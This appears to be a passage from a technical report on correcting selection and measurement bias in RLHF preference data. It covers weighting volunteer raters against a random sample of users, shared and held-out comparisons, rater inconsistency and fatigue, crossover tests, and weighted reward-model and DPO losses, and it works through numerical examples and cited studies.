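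Older studies had mixed results. Schonlau and colleagues compared 1,128 web respondents with 516 people interviewed by phone, all aged 40 or older. They weighted on demographics, self-rated health and questions about lifestyle and privacy, such as how often people travel or whether an airport search violates their privacy. The adjustment worked well for home ownership and employment but not for emotional problems or frequent pain. They attributed those failures mainly to people answering sensitive questions more frankly online, which is a difference in measurement rather than in who took part. They also review a study of Swedish election polls, in which lifestyle questions helped more than the usual demographics, and an American study in which such questions made little difference but most of the added questions were unrelated to the outcomes.

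Weighting on one answer can push another further from the truth. In the allergy survey by Yang and colleagues, the weights that brought the volunteers' rate of food allergy down to the right level gave a rate of 20.6% for seasonal allergies. Ordinary calibration gave 21.9%, and the probability sample gave 23.1%. The estimates for eczema and insect-sting allergies also moved in the wrong direction. This is probably because people with food allergies often have other allergies, so giving them less weight lowered figures that were already too low among the volunteers.

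The same could happen with preferences. If volunteers like long answers more than users do but friendly answers less, and users who like one tend to like the other, correcting for length will make the estimate for friendliness worse.

### Several comparisons for each taste

A single choice is a poor measure of a person's taste, because someone who generally likes friendly answers will sometimes pick a less friendly one that is clearer. Suppose half of all users generally prefer friendly answers, and these users volunteer as raters at three times the rate of the others. Suppose also that when two answers differ in tone, people follow their general taste 80% of the time. On a pair like this that the probability sample never rated, 65% of the volunteers pick the friendlier answer, while only 50% of all users would.

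| Shared comparisons about tone | Weighted share who prefer the friendly answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% |
| 1 | 60.5% |
| 3 | 55.7% |
| 5 | 53.2% |

Here the weights make the number of friendly choices per person match the population. Weighting on one shared comparison removes less than a third of the error, and weighting on five removes almost four fifths. This is more encouraging than the earlier case because selection now depends on a general taste that many comparisons reveal, rather than on one particular answer.

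Researchers on personalization have also faced the question of whether people's preferences have such a simple structure. *LoRe* (2025) assumes that each person's reward function is a weighted combination of a few functions that everyone shares, so someone new needs to make only a few comparisons to reveal their personal weights. If that assumption held exactly, and selection depended only on those weights, a few dozen well-chosen comparisons could be enough to correct a dataset of any size.

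A few choices do seem to reveal something about a person's preferences. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) recruited 960 people on Mechanical Turk, who made a fixed number of pairwise choices and then compared the answer a method had selected for them with a default. The method's gains with simulated users also appeared with these participants. But each person's choices and the final test concerned the same question, so the experiment doesn't show that choices about one prompt predict choices about another, as they must if the weights are to apply to comparisons the probability sample never rated.

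### Which comparisons to share

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets and sorted them by the cause of disagreement. Some prompts allowed more than one reading, and each response took a different one. Other disputes were about format or personal taste. Raters also disagreed when both responses were refusals and differed only in how they refused.

A starting set could vary five things, with several pairs for each:

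| What differs | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The facts in two sentences | The same facts in two paragraphs |
| Tone | Friendly | Matter-of-fact |
| Agreement | Supports the user's opinion | Disputes it |
| Refusal | Declines with a short apology | Declines, explains why and suggests an alternative |
| Values | Advises following a family's wishes | Advises following one's own |

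The two answers in each pair should differ in only one respect. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that the raters in Anthropic's early dataset tended to choose longer answers, but those answers may have been more helpful. If the longer answer in a shared pair also contains more facts, the analyst can't tell whether the volunteers prefer the length or the facts.

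If a company screened its raters, the screening questions belong on the list too. But a longer list can increase error. In the simulations by Robbins and colleagues, adding anxiety to the weights when it had no effect on selection raised the typical error from 6.3% to 7.5%, because the weights picked up more of the random sample's noise without correcting anything.

Developers can draw ideas for value-laden pairs from existing surveys. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started with the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do, and had language models turn individual respondents' answers into prompts with a preferred and a rejected response. A developer could borrow such prompts but would have to ask people to choose between the responses, because in *PLURAL* a language model infers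 the preferred response from survey answers. A person who tells an interviewer that family comes first may still want a chatbot to give advice that doesn't put family first.

### Why near-identical answers are useless

Developers usually produce the two responses by sampling the same model twice, so the responses are often similar. If the shared pairs are like this, users and raters will both split roughly evenly, whatever their tastes. Every rater then gets the same weight, so the estimates for the friendly answer stay at 67.5% and 78.6%. An analyst could mistake the two samples' close agreement on the shared pairs for proof that the raters are representative.

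The mathematics of choosing comparisons leads to the same conclusion. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) models a person's reward as $\theta^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ lists measurable features of a response and $\theta$ is how much the person values each one. For a choice between two responses, the standard measure of what it reveals about $\theta$, the Fisher information, is

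$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^\top,$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first. It is zero when the responses have the same features, and small when the person is almost certain to choose one of them. Good shared pairs are therefore clearly different and about equally attractive.

Sampling several models doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models, all since superseded, everyday prompts and classified the values in their answers on two scales from research on world values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In English, nearly every model's answers leaned towards the secular and self-expressive ends. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four answers from the same model fell at the traditional end, or none fell at the survival end.

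They then tested what a model could learn from such data, using GPT-4o in place of human raters so that they knew the preference. A small Llama model trained to prefer traditional values beat its untrained version 49% of the time when the candidate answers came from one model, and 56% when they came from the 21 models in PRISM. It won 81% of the time when a single model wrote four answers at once and was told to represent diverse values. GPT-4o applied the same preference each time, but only the last set of answers differed enough for it to choose between them on that basis.

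### Community Alignment as a design to copy

The project behind Community Alignment involved two separate groups of people who together look much like the two samples this method needs. The first group was 15,000 survey respondents, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts about ordinary uses, such as a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother. Each prompt came with one default answer from a Llama model and three hand-picked ones, two at opposite ends of a value scale and one in between. They chose sets whose answers were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible.

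They had first run a pilot with about 200 people per country, who judged answers to ten prompts and could describe a better answer if none suited them. The pilot showed which differences in values divided people most. Before paying for a random sample, a developer could run a similar pilot to learn whether its users disagree more about tone or about refusals.

The values people preferred varied widely within each country but little between countries, so weighting raters by country would have corrected little on these prompts. But the size of the disagreement depends on the choices offered. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone picked the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. For shared comparisons, it would be better to offer only the contrasting answers, without the default.

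Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts at random, so each prompt got about 1,000 answers per country, enough for a margin of error of about three points. But only about 320 people per country saw any given pair of prompts. An analyst who models selection on several answers at once needs to know how those answers correlate, so it would be simpler to give everyone the same 20 or 30 prompts.

The second group, 3,603 paid annotators from a data-labeling platform, produced the comparisons in the dataset and corresponds to the volunteer sample. They wrote many of the prompts themselves, but at least ten annotators rated each of 2,582 fixed prompts. Ten ratings are too few to measure the share of people who prefer a response, but enough to discard prompts on which nearly everyone agrees. Since the median annotator made 67 comparisons, a developer can also check which choices best predict a person's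 other choices, and have both samples rate those comparisons.

Neither group is a probability sample. The survey firm YouGov recruited the 15,000 from people who had signed up for its panels, matching each country on age, gender, education and region. To apply the method, a developer would replace the 15,000 with a random sample of its users and have its annotators rate the same fixed comparisons.

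### Holding some comparisons out

The condition for carrying the weights over to new comparisons concerns answers that the probability sample never gave, so no test can confirm it for all of them. But the analyst can have both samples rate a few extra comparisons and leave these out of the weighting. If the weighted self-selected raters and the probability sample disagree on them, the weights don't carry over.

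Robbins and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They weight each sample separately to represent the population, then divide the difference between the two averages by its standard error. In their caregiver data, 23 of 31 outcomes differed significantly before weighting and none did afterwards. This result isn't conclusive, because the random sample had only 72 people. In the simulation where depression itself drove selection, the same test detected the problem in 47% of runs.

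With 1,000 random respondents, the test is much stronger. If the comparison about friendliness were held out, the random sample would give about 55% and the weighted raters 74.3%, and the test would easily detect the difference. It would detect an error of five points about 80% of the time. Testing many comparisons also produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, at least one would be flagged by chance about 40% of the time.

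Which comparisons the analyst holds out matters as much as how many. If the weights are built from four pairs about tone and tested on a fifth, they will probably pass even if the raters are badly skewed on refusals. A harder test leaves out one whole kind of comparison at a time. For example, the analyst could build the weights without any refusal pairs and check whether they still predict how the random sample chooses between refusals. If they don't, refusal pairs belong in the weights, and the raters may well be skewed on other subjects for which nobody thought to give both groups the same comparisons.

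## Checking that both samples measured the same preference

When the weighted raters and the random sample disagree on a held-out comparison, the weights may not account for some way in which volunteers differ from other users. The two groups may also mean different things by "better". For example, a contractor following a guideline in a labeling tool could judge the same two responses by different criteria than a user filling in a survey on a phone. Wang and colleagues assume that both samples record the same $y$, and their method doesn't check this.

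### What a five-point difference costs

In the invented population of 10,000 users, half prefer the longer of two answers. Suppose the raters' tool asks which answer they would rather receive, the survey asks which is more useful, and the survey wording adds five percentage points to the longer answer's share. The outcome model then predicts 55%, and the corrected share matches that prediction, as it did when refusals biased the survey. The reward model's score gap is therefore 0.20 when it should be zero.

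A shift in the raters' own answers has a different effect. Take the comparison between a friendly and a matter-of-fact answer, which only the raters judge and on which the true share for the friendly answer is 55%:

| What goes wrong | Corrected share, longer answer (true 50%) | Corrected share, friendly answer (true 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| The survey wording adds five points to the longer answer | 55% | 57.5% |
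| The work version leads one in five raters who like shorter answers to pick the longer one | 50% | 53.4% |
| The work version adds five points to the friendly answer | 50% | 60% |

In the middle row, the estimate for length is still correct because the random sample determines it, but the estimate for friendliness is wrong because some raters have the wrong weight. In the last row, the weights are right but the ratings are wrong, and no weighting can correct them.

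In ordinary surveys, such errors can be larger than any that weighting removes. In *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, Sen and Lahiri (2024) reanalyzed the three opt-in surveys and three probability panels from Pew's comparison with government data. Using 12 yes-or-no questions, they weighted the opt-in respondents with the pseudo-likelihood of Chen, Li and Wu. The opt-in surveys had average errors of 9.1, 9.2 and 6.5 points, slightly larger than with Pew's own weights. The probability panels had average errors of 2.5, 3.9 and 2.4 points.

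One reason is that some opt-in respondents say yes to everything. Between 6% and 11% reported receiving at least three of four government benefits, such as food stamps and workers' compensation, though the true figure is 0.1%. Sen and Lahiri used two of the opt-in surveys and two of the panels to estimate the bias for each question and age group, then subtracted it from the third opt-in survey. This reduced the largest error from 22 points to 9. They attribute the bias to measurement, but the difference between a weighted opt-in survey and a panel also includes any selection bias the weighting did not remove, and separating the two requires an experiment.

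### Raters who write their own prompts

The topics PRISM's participants chose depended partly on who they were. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains why this can mislead a reward model. A person's goal affects both the prompt they write and the response they choose. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model may then learn that jargon suits anyone who asks such a question.

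Representative raters don't prevent this. Suppose half of all users are students and half are professionals checking facts. Students would choose the longer answer 90% of the time when the prompt asks for an explanation and 50% of the time when it asks for a fact. Professionals would choose it 50% and 10% of the time. If everyone judged explanations, raters would choose the longer answer 70% of the time. But if students write all the requests for explanations, raters choose the longer answer for 90% of those requests, and the score gap is 2.20 instead of 0.85.

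Whether the 90% figure is wrong depends on what it is meant to estimate. If only students ask the deployed model for explanations, the figure correctly describes the people who will read them. It is misleading when raters write different prompts than they would as users, for instance because a company told them to try to provoke harmful answers.

To predict choices on new prompts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require what they call overlap. Write $c$ for a person's goal and $z$ for the features of a prompt and its two responses that influence the choice. The condition is

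$$0 < P(z \mid c) < 1 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ and } c,$$

so people with each goal must have some chance of judging every kind of comparison. This resembles the requirement that every user have some chance of becoming a rater, but a pool of raters can meet that one and still fail here. If no student ever judged a request for a fact, giving students more weight would not reveal what they would have chosen.

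Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters on Anthropic's early dataset, in which raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Using synthetic labels that another team had added to score each set by the other goal, they varied $\rho$, the share of training examples in which the type of prompt matched the rater's goal. At $\rho = 0.5$, prompt type and goal are unrelated. At $\rho = 1$, people with a given goal judge only one type of prompt, as in the original data.

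They trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons, half for each goal, and told all three which goal applied. The basic model received the goal as one more input. A two-headed model first summarized the text and then scored it with a separate component for each goal. The adversarial model added a penalty when someone could guess the goal from the summary, which discourages it from relying on the type of prompt. These are their accuracies on new comparisons, where guessing would give 50%:

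| $\rho$ in training | Basic, mismatched prompts | Two-headed, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

As $\rho$ rises, accuracy improves slightly on matched prompts but falls nearly to chance on mismatched ones. A developer who tests the model only on prompts like those in the training data would see only the improvement. The adversarial design recovers some of the lost accuracy as long as the training data contain a few mismatched examples. At $\rho = 1$ they contain none, and the adversarial design does no better than the basic model.

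The experiment probably understates the practical difficulty in one respect, because the researchers knew each person's goal, which a developer usually doesn't know. But the labels for mismatched prompts were synthetic, and helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more sharply than most users' goals do.

A developer can look for this problem by checking whether covariates predict the prompts that raters write, and whether the gap between raters and users changes when both judge fixed prompts. The remedy is to assign prompts at random, ideally ones that users have written. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking raters to explain their choices, which could reveal some of their goals.

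### Guidelines, wording and effort

Companies train their raters and might tell them to reward complete answers or penalize flattery, while a sampled user just picks the answer they like. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how much instructions can change recorded choices. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle that collects coins on its way to a goal. They could judge a clip by the points it earned or by how close its moves were to the best possible ones, and these rules sometimes favor different clips. Training people in either rule brought their choices close to it. Changing only the question had smaller effects, which were significant in some settings. Comparing chatbot responses is a different task, but in this game people's choices changed even though the rewards stayed the same.

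Even the purpose of a question can change how people answer it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code with the same description. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite similar evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will train a system. Raters know that their answers will be used this way, but survey respondents may not.

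A guideline effect shows up as a difference between trained raters and new recruits who came through the same channel. Trained raters may also agree with each other unusually often, since detailed instructions can increase agreement. The simplest remedy is to have raters answer the users' question on the shared comparisons before their training begins. The developer can keep its guidelines for other work. A trained rater who checks sources is probably a better judge of accuracy than a user who skims the answer, and the developer may not want to match users' choices about accuracy at all.

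Small differences in wording can matter too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a small survey with minor wording changes, such as asking how much people "like" or "prefer" an answer. About 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content, though the paper doesn't present this as a controlled experiment. Translation adds further differences. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan workers whose labels looked wrong because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects than their English equivalents.

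Layout is easier to control. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason. If the survey always puts the longer answer on the right and the work tool shuffles the answers, the samples will differ for that reason alone. Both the survey and the tool should randomize the order, and the analyst can check whether position affects choices more in one sample than in the other.

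Effort can affect answers when one choice takes more work than another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected fewer wrong figures when a correction required an extra step. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Unlike preferences, this task had right answers, but a labeling tool that requires a written reason only when a rater marks a response as harmful could discourage that choice in the same way. The remedy is to make every option take the same amount of work in both versions. Equal pay seems less urgent given these results, although pay may still affect who takes part.

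Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. People skeptical of AI caught more errors. If enthusiasts are more likely to become raters, the two samples could differ in how carefully they read as well as in what they like.

### Ties and rating scales

Suppose the survey lets people answer "no preference" and the work tool doesn't. In the invented population, let 4,000 users clearly prefer the longer answer and 3,000 the shorter, while 3,000 hardly care. If forced to choose, 1,000 of the last group pick the longer answer and 2,000 the shorter:

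| How the analyst treats people who hardly care | Share for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Forces them to choose | 50% |
| Counts each as half a vote for each answer | 55% |
| Leaves them out | 57.1% |

Counting "no preference" as half a vote for each answer, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, produces the same five-point error as the change in wording. None of the three figures is uniquely correct, but both samples must use the same rule. It is probably best to offer "no preference" in both and then ask those who pick it which answer they would take if they had to choose. The analyst can then apply any of the rules and see how much the result depends on the choice.

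Rating scales cause more trouble because one person's 70 may be another's 90. Converting each person's two ratings into a choice avoids comparing scores across people, but the result may differ from the choice that person would make. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 finding that people sometimes choose one option and still give the rejected one a higher score. Ratings from one sample are therefore a doubtful match for choices from the other. If the raters' dataset contains only scores, the survey should use the same scale and labels, and should show or hide the number as the work tool does.

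### Old responses and mismatched categories

The self-selected raters may have judged responses from a model that no longer exists. If the survey team generates new responses by entering the same prompts into the current model, the two samples will have only the prompts in common. Both samples have to see the same stored responses, with the same formatting.

Even if both samples judge identical text, they judge it at different times. Among PRISM participants who returned after two years, daily use of language models had risen sixfold, and people who use chatbots every day may have less patience for long answers. To check for such changes, a group of raters can judge some of the old pairs again at the time of the survey. If their choices have changed, the original ratings are out of date, even if the raters were representative when they made them.

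A reward model can also learn the wrong preference from old responses. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined a preference that gave three quarters of the weight to how well a response followed instructions and one quarter to truthfulness. When the two qualities were unrelated in the training data, the reward model correctly ranked 64.5% of pairs in which one response was better on one quality and worse on the other. When their correlation was 0.9, it correctly ranked 57.8%. On pairs like those in the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. Suppose an old model's longer answers were usually more accurate, but a newer model's are not. The developer can't tell from the old ratings whether people were choosing length or accuracy, but can investigate by adding current responses to the shared comparisons.

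Covariates, like preferences, need to be measured the same way in both sources. A register counts a person's conversations, whereas panel members report how often they use a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 occasional users describe themselves as frequent. Including them lowers the share of self-described frequent users in the survey who prefer the longer answer to 56.7%, while the share among the rest stays at 40%. The register still divides users evenly between frequent and occasional, so the outcome model predicts an overall share of 48.3% instead of 50%.

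This error is easier to spot than most. The share of frequent users is 60% based on the survey but 50% in the register, a gap far too large to be chance in a sample of 1,000. If the developer drew the sample from its account list, it can take everyone's frequency from the register. If it used a national panel, it can merge categories until they match in both sources, or ask some account holders the panel's question and compare their answers with the logs.

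Schifeling, Reiter and DeYoreo (2016), in *Data Fusion for Correcting Measurement Errors*, correct a misreported covariate, education, in the American Community Survey by using the National Survey of College Graduates, which measures it well. Because they do not have both measurements for the same people, the data alone cannot show how the errors arise, so they also examine how the results change under other assumptions. A developer with only a panel and a register would have to do the same.

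### Tired and distressed raters

A sampled user might judge 30 comparisons in one session, while a paid rater might judge hundreds in a week. Fleisig and colleagues note that labeling projects often don't limit how much one person can label, so a dataset may mostly reflect its most prolific contributors. If paid raters' standards change as they work, the two samples' judgments will differ even if everyone started with the same preferences.

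*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a more specific hypothesis, that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference work itself, or carry over from safety labeling, where raters read violent or abusive material.

The evidence so far concerns only working conditions. Research and press reports document psychological strain, low pay, heavy workloads and little support among content moderators and safety labelers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that little direct evidence exists about people who rank responses. They report no measurements of raters and draw no conclusions about how any particular model was trained.

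Their arithmetic shows why more data would not solve the problem if it exists. If a fraction $f$ of ratings comes from people in such a state, and the state changes their probability of choosing a response by $\delta$, the overall share becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With illustrative values of $f = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the shift is three percentage points, and a true preference of 50% gives a score gap of 0.12 in the reward model. The shift would be five points if, for example, a quarter of the ratings moved by 20 points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not change the shift, $f\delta$.

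Shared conditions also make the estimate less precise. If raters work in groups of $n$ and the correlation between answers within a group is $r$, the variance is multiplied by $1 + (n-1)r$. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 48 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 14 points instead of 3.1. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

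They make five predictions. The one most directly about raters is that their preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires a company's internal records. The other four concern the behavior of trained models. For example, they predict that unusually comforting responses should be concentrated on prompts about crisis or loneliness. That pattern would be weak evidence about the raters because it could have other causes, such as a deliberate guideline.

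A developer has records that outsiders lack, so it can check whether a rater's choices change during a session and whether the choices of raters who share a schedule or a new rubric change at the same time. The hypothesis becomes less plausible if choices stay stable once the analyst accounts for topic, model version and changes in the rubric. If choices do drift, the developer still has to rule out differences in the later tasks as the cause. It could do this by randomizing the order of comparisons and assigning distressing prompts at random, with limits that protect the raters.

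Ordinary fatigue can be handled by keeping sessions short and placing the shared comparisons near the start, when a rater's experience is closest to that of someone answering a survey. The unshared comparisons will still include tired judgments, so it is worth repeating a few shared ones late in the session to measure how much judgments change.

### Answers without a stable preference

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM and found 44 cases in which a person gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and that in 14 the person had formed a judgment on the spot from whatever seemed important.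 Because the researchers selected cases with large differences, these numbers show the kinds of inconsistency but not how common it is.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. When researchers compared ratings on three pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably see a difference between the requests in some pairs.

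In the same work, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme and compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread across random groups of the same size. They counted people below the median on this ratio as consistent, and these people rated requests as more harmful by 13.2 points on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether a majority scored it above 50.

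The appendix gives smaller counts. Compared with the verdicts from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only consistent raters were used and for 11 when only inconsistent raters were used. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips is 11.3%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters flips about one verdict in nine rather than almost one in five.

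The ratio may also count some discernment as inconsistency. Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so a careful rater who gives low scores to mild ones and high scores to dangerous ones will have a wide spread. The result shows that the verdict depends on which raters remain, but not that the excluded raters had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

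Their most troublesome finding for weighting may be that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so an analyst can't adjust for inconsistency with the covariates in a register. Removing inconsistent people from the probability sample would also cause a problem, because the sample would then represent only users with settled views, and in PluriHarms those people were stricter.

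Wu tested stability in another way. Fifty people on Prolific chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, four per person, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps. Some of their explanations praised features that only the rejected response had.

The experiment mainly shows that people remember little about such choices and will defend either one. Asking raters to explain a choice afterwards is therefore a poor check on it, and the result casts some doubt on using explanations to infer raters' goals. But it doesn't show that nine choices in ten mean nothing. The participants chose before the swap, and those choices may have been sincere. After the swap they no longer had the two responses side by side, and some explanations still matched the original choice.

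Random inconsistency in people's answers can undo much of the correction. Suppose that in both samples, 10% of answers to the shared comparison about length are the opposite of the person's real preference. The random sample still splits 50–50. But 150 of the 600 raters who recorded a preference for the shorter answer really prefer longer ones, and the analyst gives them too much weight. The corrected share for the friendly answer is then 60.4% instead of 55%. The raw share was 67.5%, so a 10% error rate undoes more than 40% of the correction.

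Repeating items shows how common such slips are. If each answer is independently wrong with probability $e$, two answers to the same comparison disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is 18% when $e$ is 10%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and offering an "unsure" option. Including several shared comparisons for each taste limits the effect of any one slip.

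Consistent raters may still be answering different questions. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and someone who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both pass a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria. A developer should also interview a similar number of sampled users to find out whether the two groups understand the question in the same way.

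### A crossover test

Many of these differences occur together, so finding them one at a time would be slow. A randomized test can measure their combined effect. The developer gives some volunteers the survey version of the shared comparisons and some sampled users the work version, including its instructions, interface and payment. The rest of each group gets its usual version.

Suppose that the survey version leads one in ten people who would otherwise choose the shorter answer to choose the longer one. The test would give these shares for the longer answer, on average:

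| | Work version | Survey version |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of users | 50% | 55% |
| Volunteers | 75% | 77.5% |

Differences across a row show the effect of the version, and differences down a column show the effect of selection. Without the crossover, the developer would see only the volunteers' 75% and the users' 55%, and would put the selection effect at 20 points instead of 25. Both groups have to take part because the survey version adds five points among users but only 2.5 among volunteers, fewer of whom have a choice to change. If only the volunteers saw both versions, subtracting their 2.5 points from the users' 55% would leave half of the error.

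The next step is to compare people who match on the recorded covariates, such as frequency of use, age and country, and who received the same version. If matched volunteers and users still choose differently, selection probably depends on the preference itself or on something the register doesn't record. Experience could also explain the difference, since someone who has followed a guideline for months may keep applying it in the survey version. To separate selection from experience, the developer can randomly assign new recruits to answer the shared comparisons before or after training.

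Each person can also answer some comparisons in both versions, a week or two apart and in random order. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on one comparison, the developer needs about 1,570 people in each of two separate groups, or 3,140 in all, but only about 620 if everyone answers in both versions and 20% change their answer. Some people will change their answer regardless of the version, so another group should answer the same version twice. If 18% of that group also switch, most of the switching between versions is noise, and only a tendency to switch in one direction suggests that the version affected the answers.

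People who happen to be in both samples provide similar evidence at no extra cost. Kim and Tam (2020), in *Data integration by combining big data and survey sample data*, use them when the large volunteer dataset records an answer $y_i^*$ that differs systematically from the true one:

$$y_i^* = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_i + e_i.$$

They use $y_i^*$ only to weight the probability sample, so that the volunteers within it match the known number of volunteers and the known total of their $y_i^*$. They then average the sample's own $y_i$ with those weights, so errors in the volunteers' answers make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The method requires some raters to be in the probability sample. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 200 in the invented population, but almost certainly none for a company with 40 contractors and millions of users.

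This remedy assumes the survey's answer is correct, so it can't help if the survey wording caused the problem. It also doesn't help with comparisons that only the raters judged. To adjust those, the developer needs the crossover to show a similar effect on many different comparisons. If the work version adds about five points to friendly answers every time, the analyst can reasonably adjust for that elsewhere. If it adds ten points on one pair and nothing on the next, no single adjustment will work, and the developer should change the work version to match the survey and collect the ratings again.

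## Training a model on the weighted preferences

Once both samples measure the same preference, each rater's weight can go into the training loss. A weighted average is enough to estimate how many users prefer a friendly answer. But a developer also has to fit a neural network to the comparisons, and some common training choices reduce or cancel the effect of the weights.

### The weighted loss

Rater $i$ has a weight $p_i$ from the empirical likelihood step and has judged $m_i$ comparisons. Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the score of the response this rater chose in comparison $j$ minus the score of the one they rejected. The weighted loss is

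$$L = -\sum_{i \in B} \frac{p_i}{m_i} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log \sigma(\Delta_{ij}).$$

A reward model supplies the two scores directly. For direct preference optimization (DPO), the same loss applies with

$$\Delta_{ij} = \tau\left[\log\frac{q(\text{chosen})}{q_0(\text{chosen})} - \log\frac{q(\text{rejected})}{q_0(\text{rejected})}\right].$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the language model in training writes a given response to the prompt, and $q_0$ is the same probability before this stage of training. A larger $\tau$ keeps the language model closer to where it started. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses a DPO loss of this form, though its weights come from a different source.

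Without the division by $m_i$, prolific raters can undo the correction. In the invented population, the group of 1,500 raters who prefer longer answers has half of the total weight, and the group of 500 who prefer shorter ones has the other half. Suppose every comparison sets a longer answer against a shorter one, and raters in the first group judge 60 comparisons each while those in the second judge 20. If each comparison gets its rater's full weight, three quarters of the weight in the loss favors longer answers, and the score gap is back at 1.10. Dividing by $m_i$ returns the gap to zero.

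Dividing by $m_i$ is right when developers assign pairs at random from a common pool, because a rater with 60 comparisons is then three times as likely to have judged any particular pair as a rater with 20. For the shared comparisons, which every rater judged once, the weight should be $p_i$ alone. Dividing by $m_i$ would leave the prolific group with a quarter of the weight on those pairs, and the model would learn that 25% of users prefer the longer answer.

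### Normalizing and trimming

Networks learn from small batches of comparisons, and the total weight varies from batch to batch. Sana and colleagues therefore divide each batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that batch:

$$\frac{\sum_b \omega_b\,\ell_b}{\sum_b \omega_b}, \qquad \omega_b = \frac{p_i}{m_i} \text{ for the rater who made comparison } b.$$

This keeps the size of the training steps steady, and multiplying all the weights by a constant no longer changes anything. (It has nothing to do with the network layer called batch normalization.) But it introduces a bias when batches are small. With one comparison per batch, the weight cancels completely. The table shows what the model would learn about length in the invented population if every rater made the same number of comparisons and all of them were about length:

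| Comparisons per batch | Learned share who prefer the longer answer (true 50%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 58.5% |
| 8 | 54.3% |
| 32 | 51.0% |

Large training runs split each batch over several processors. If eight processors each handle four comparisons and normalize the weights separately, the result is 58.5% instead of 51.0%. Sana and colleagues avoid this by summing the weights over the whole batch before normalizing. A developer could also divide by a fixed number, such as the average weight in the dataset, which removes the bias but makes the step size less steady.

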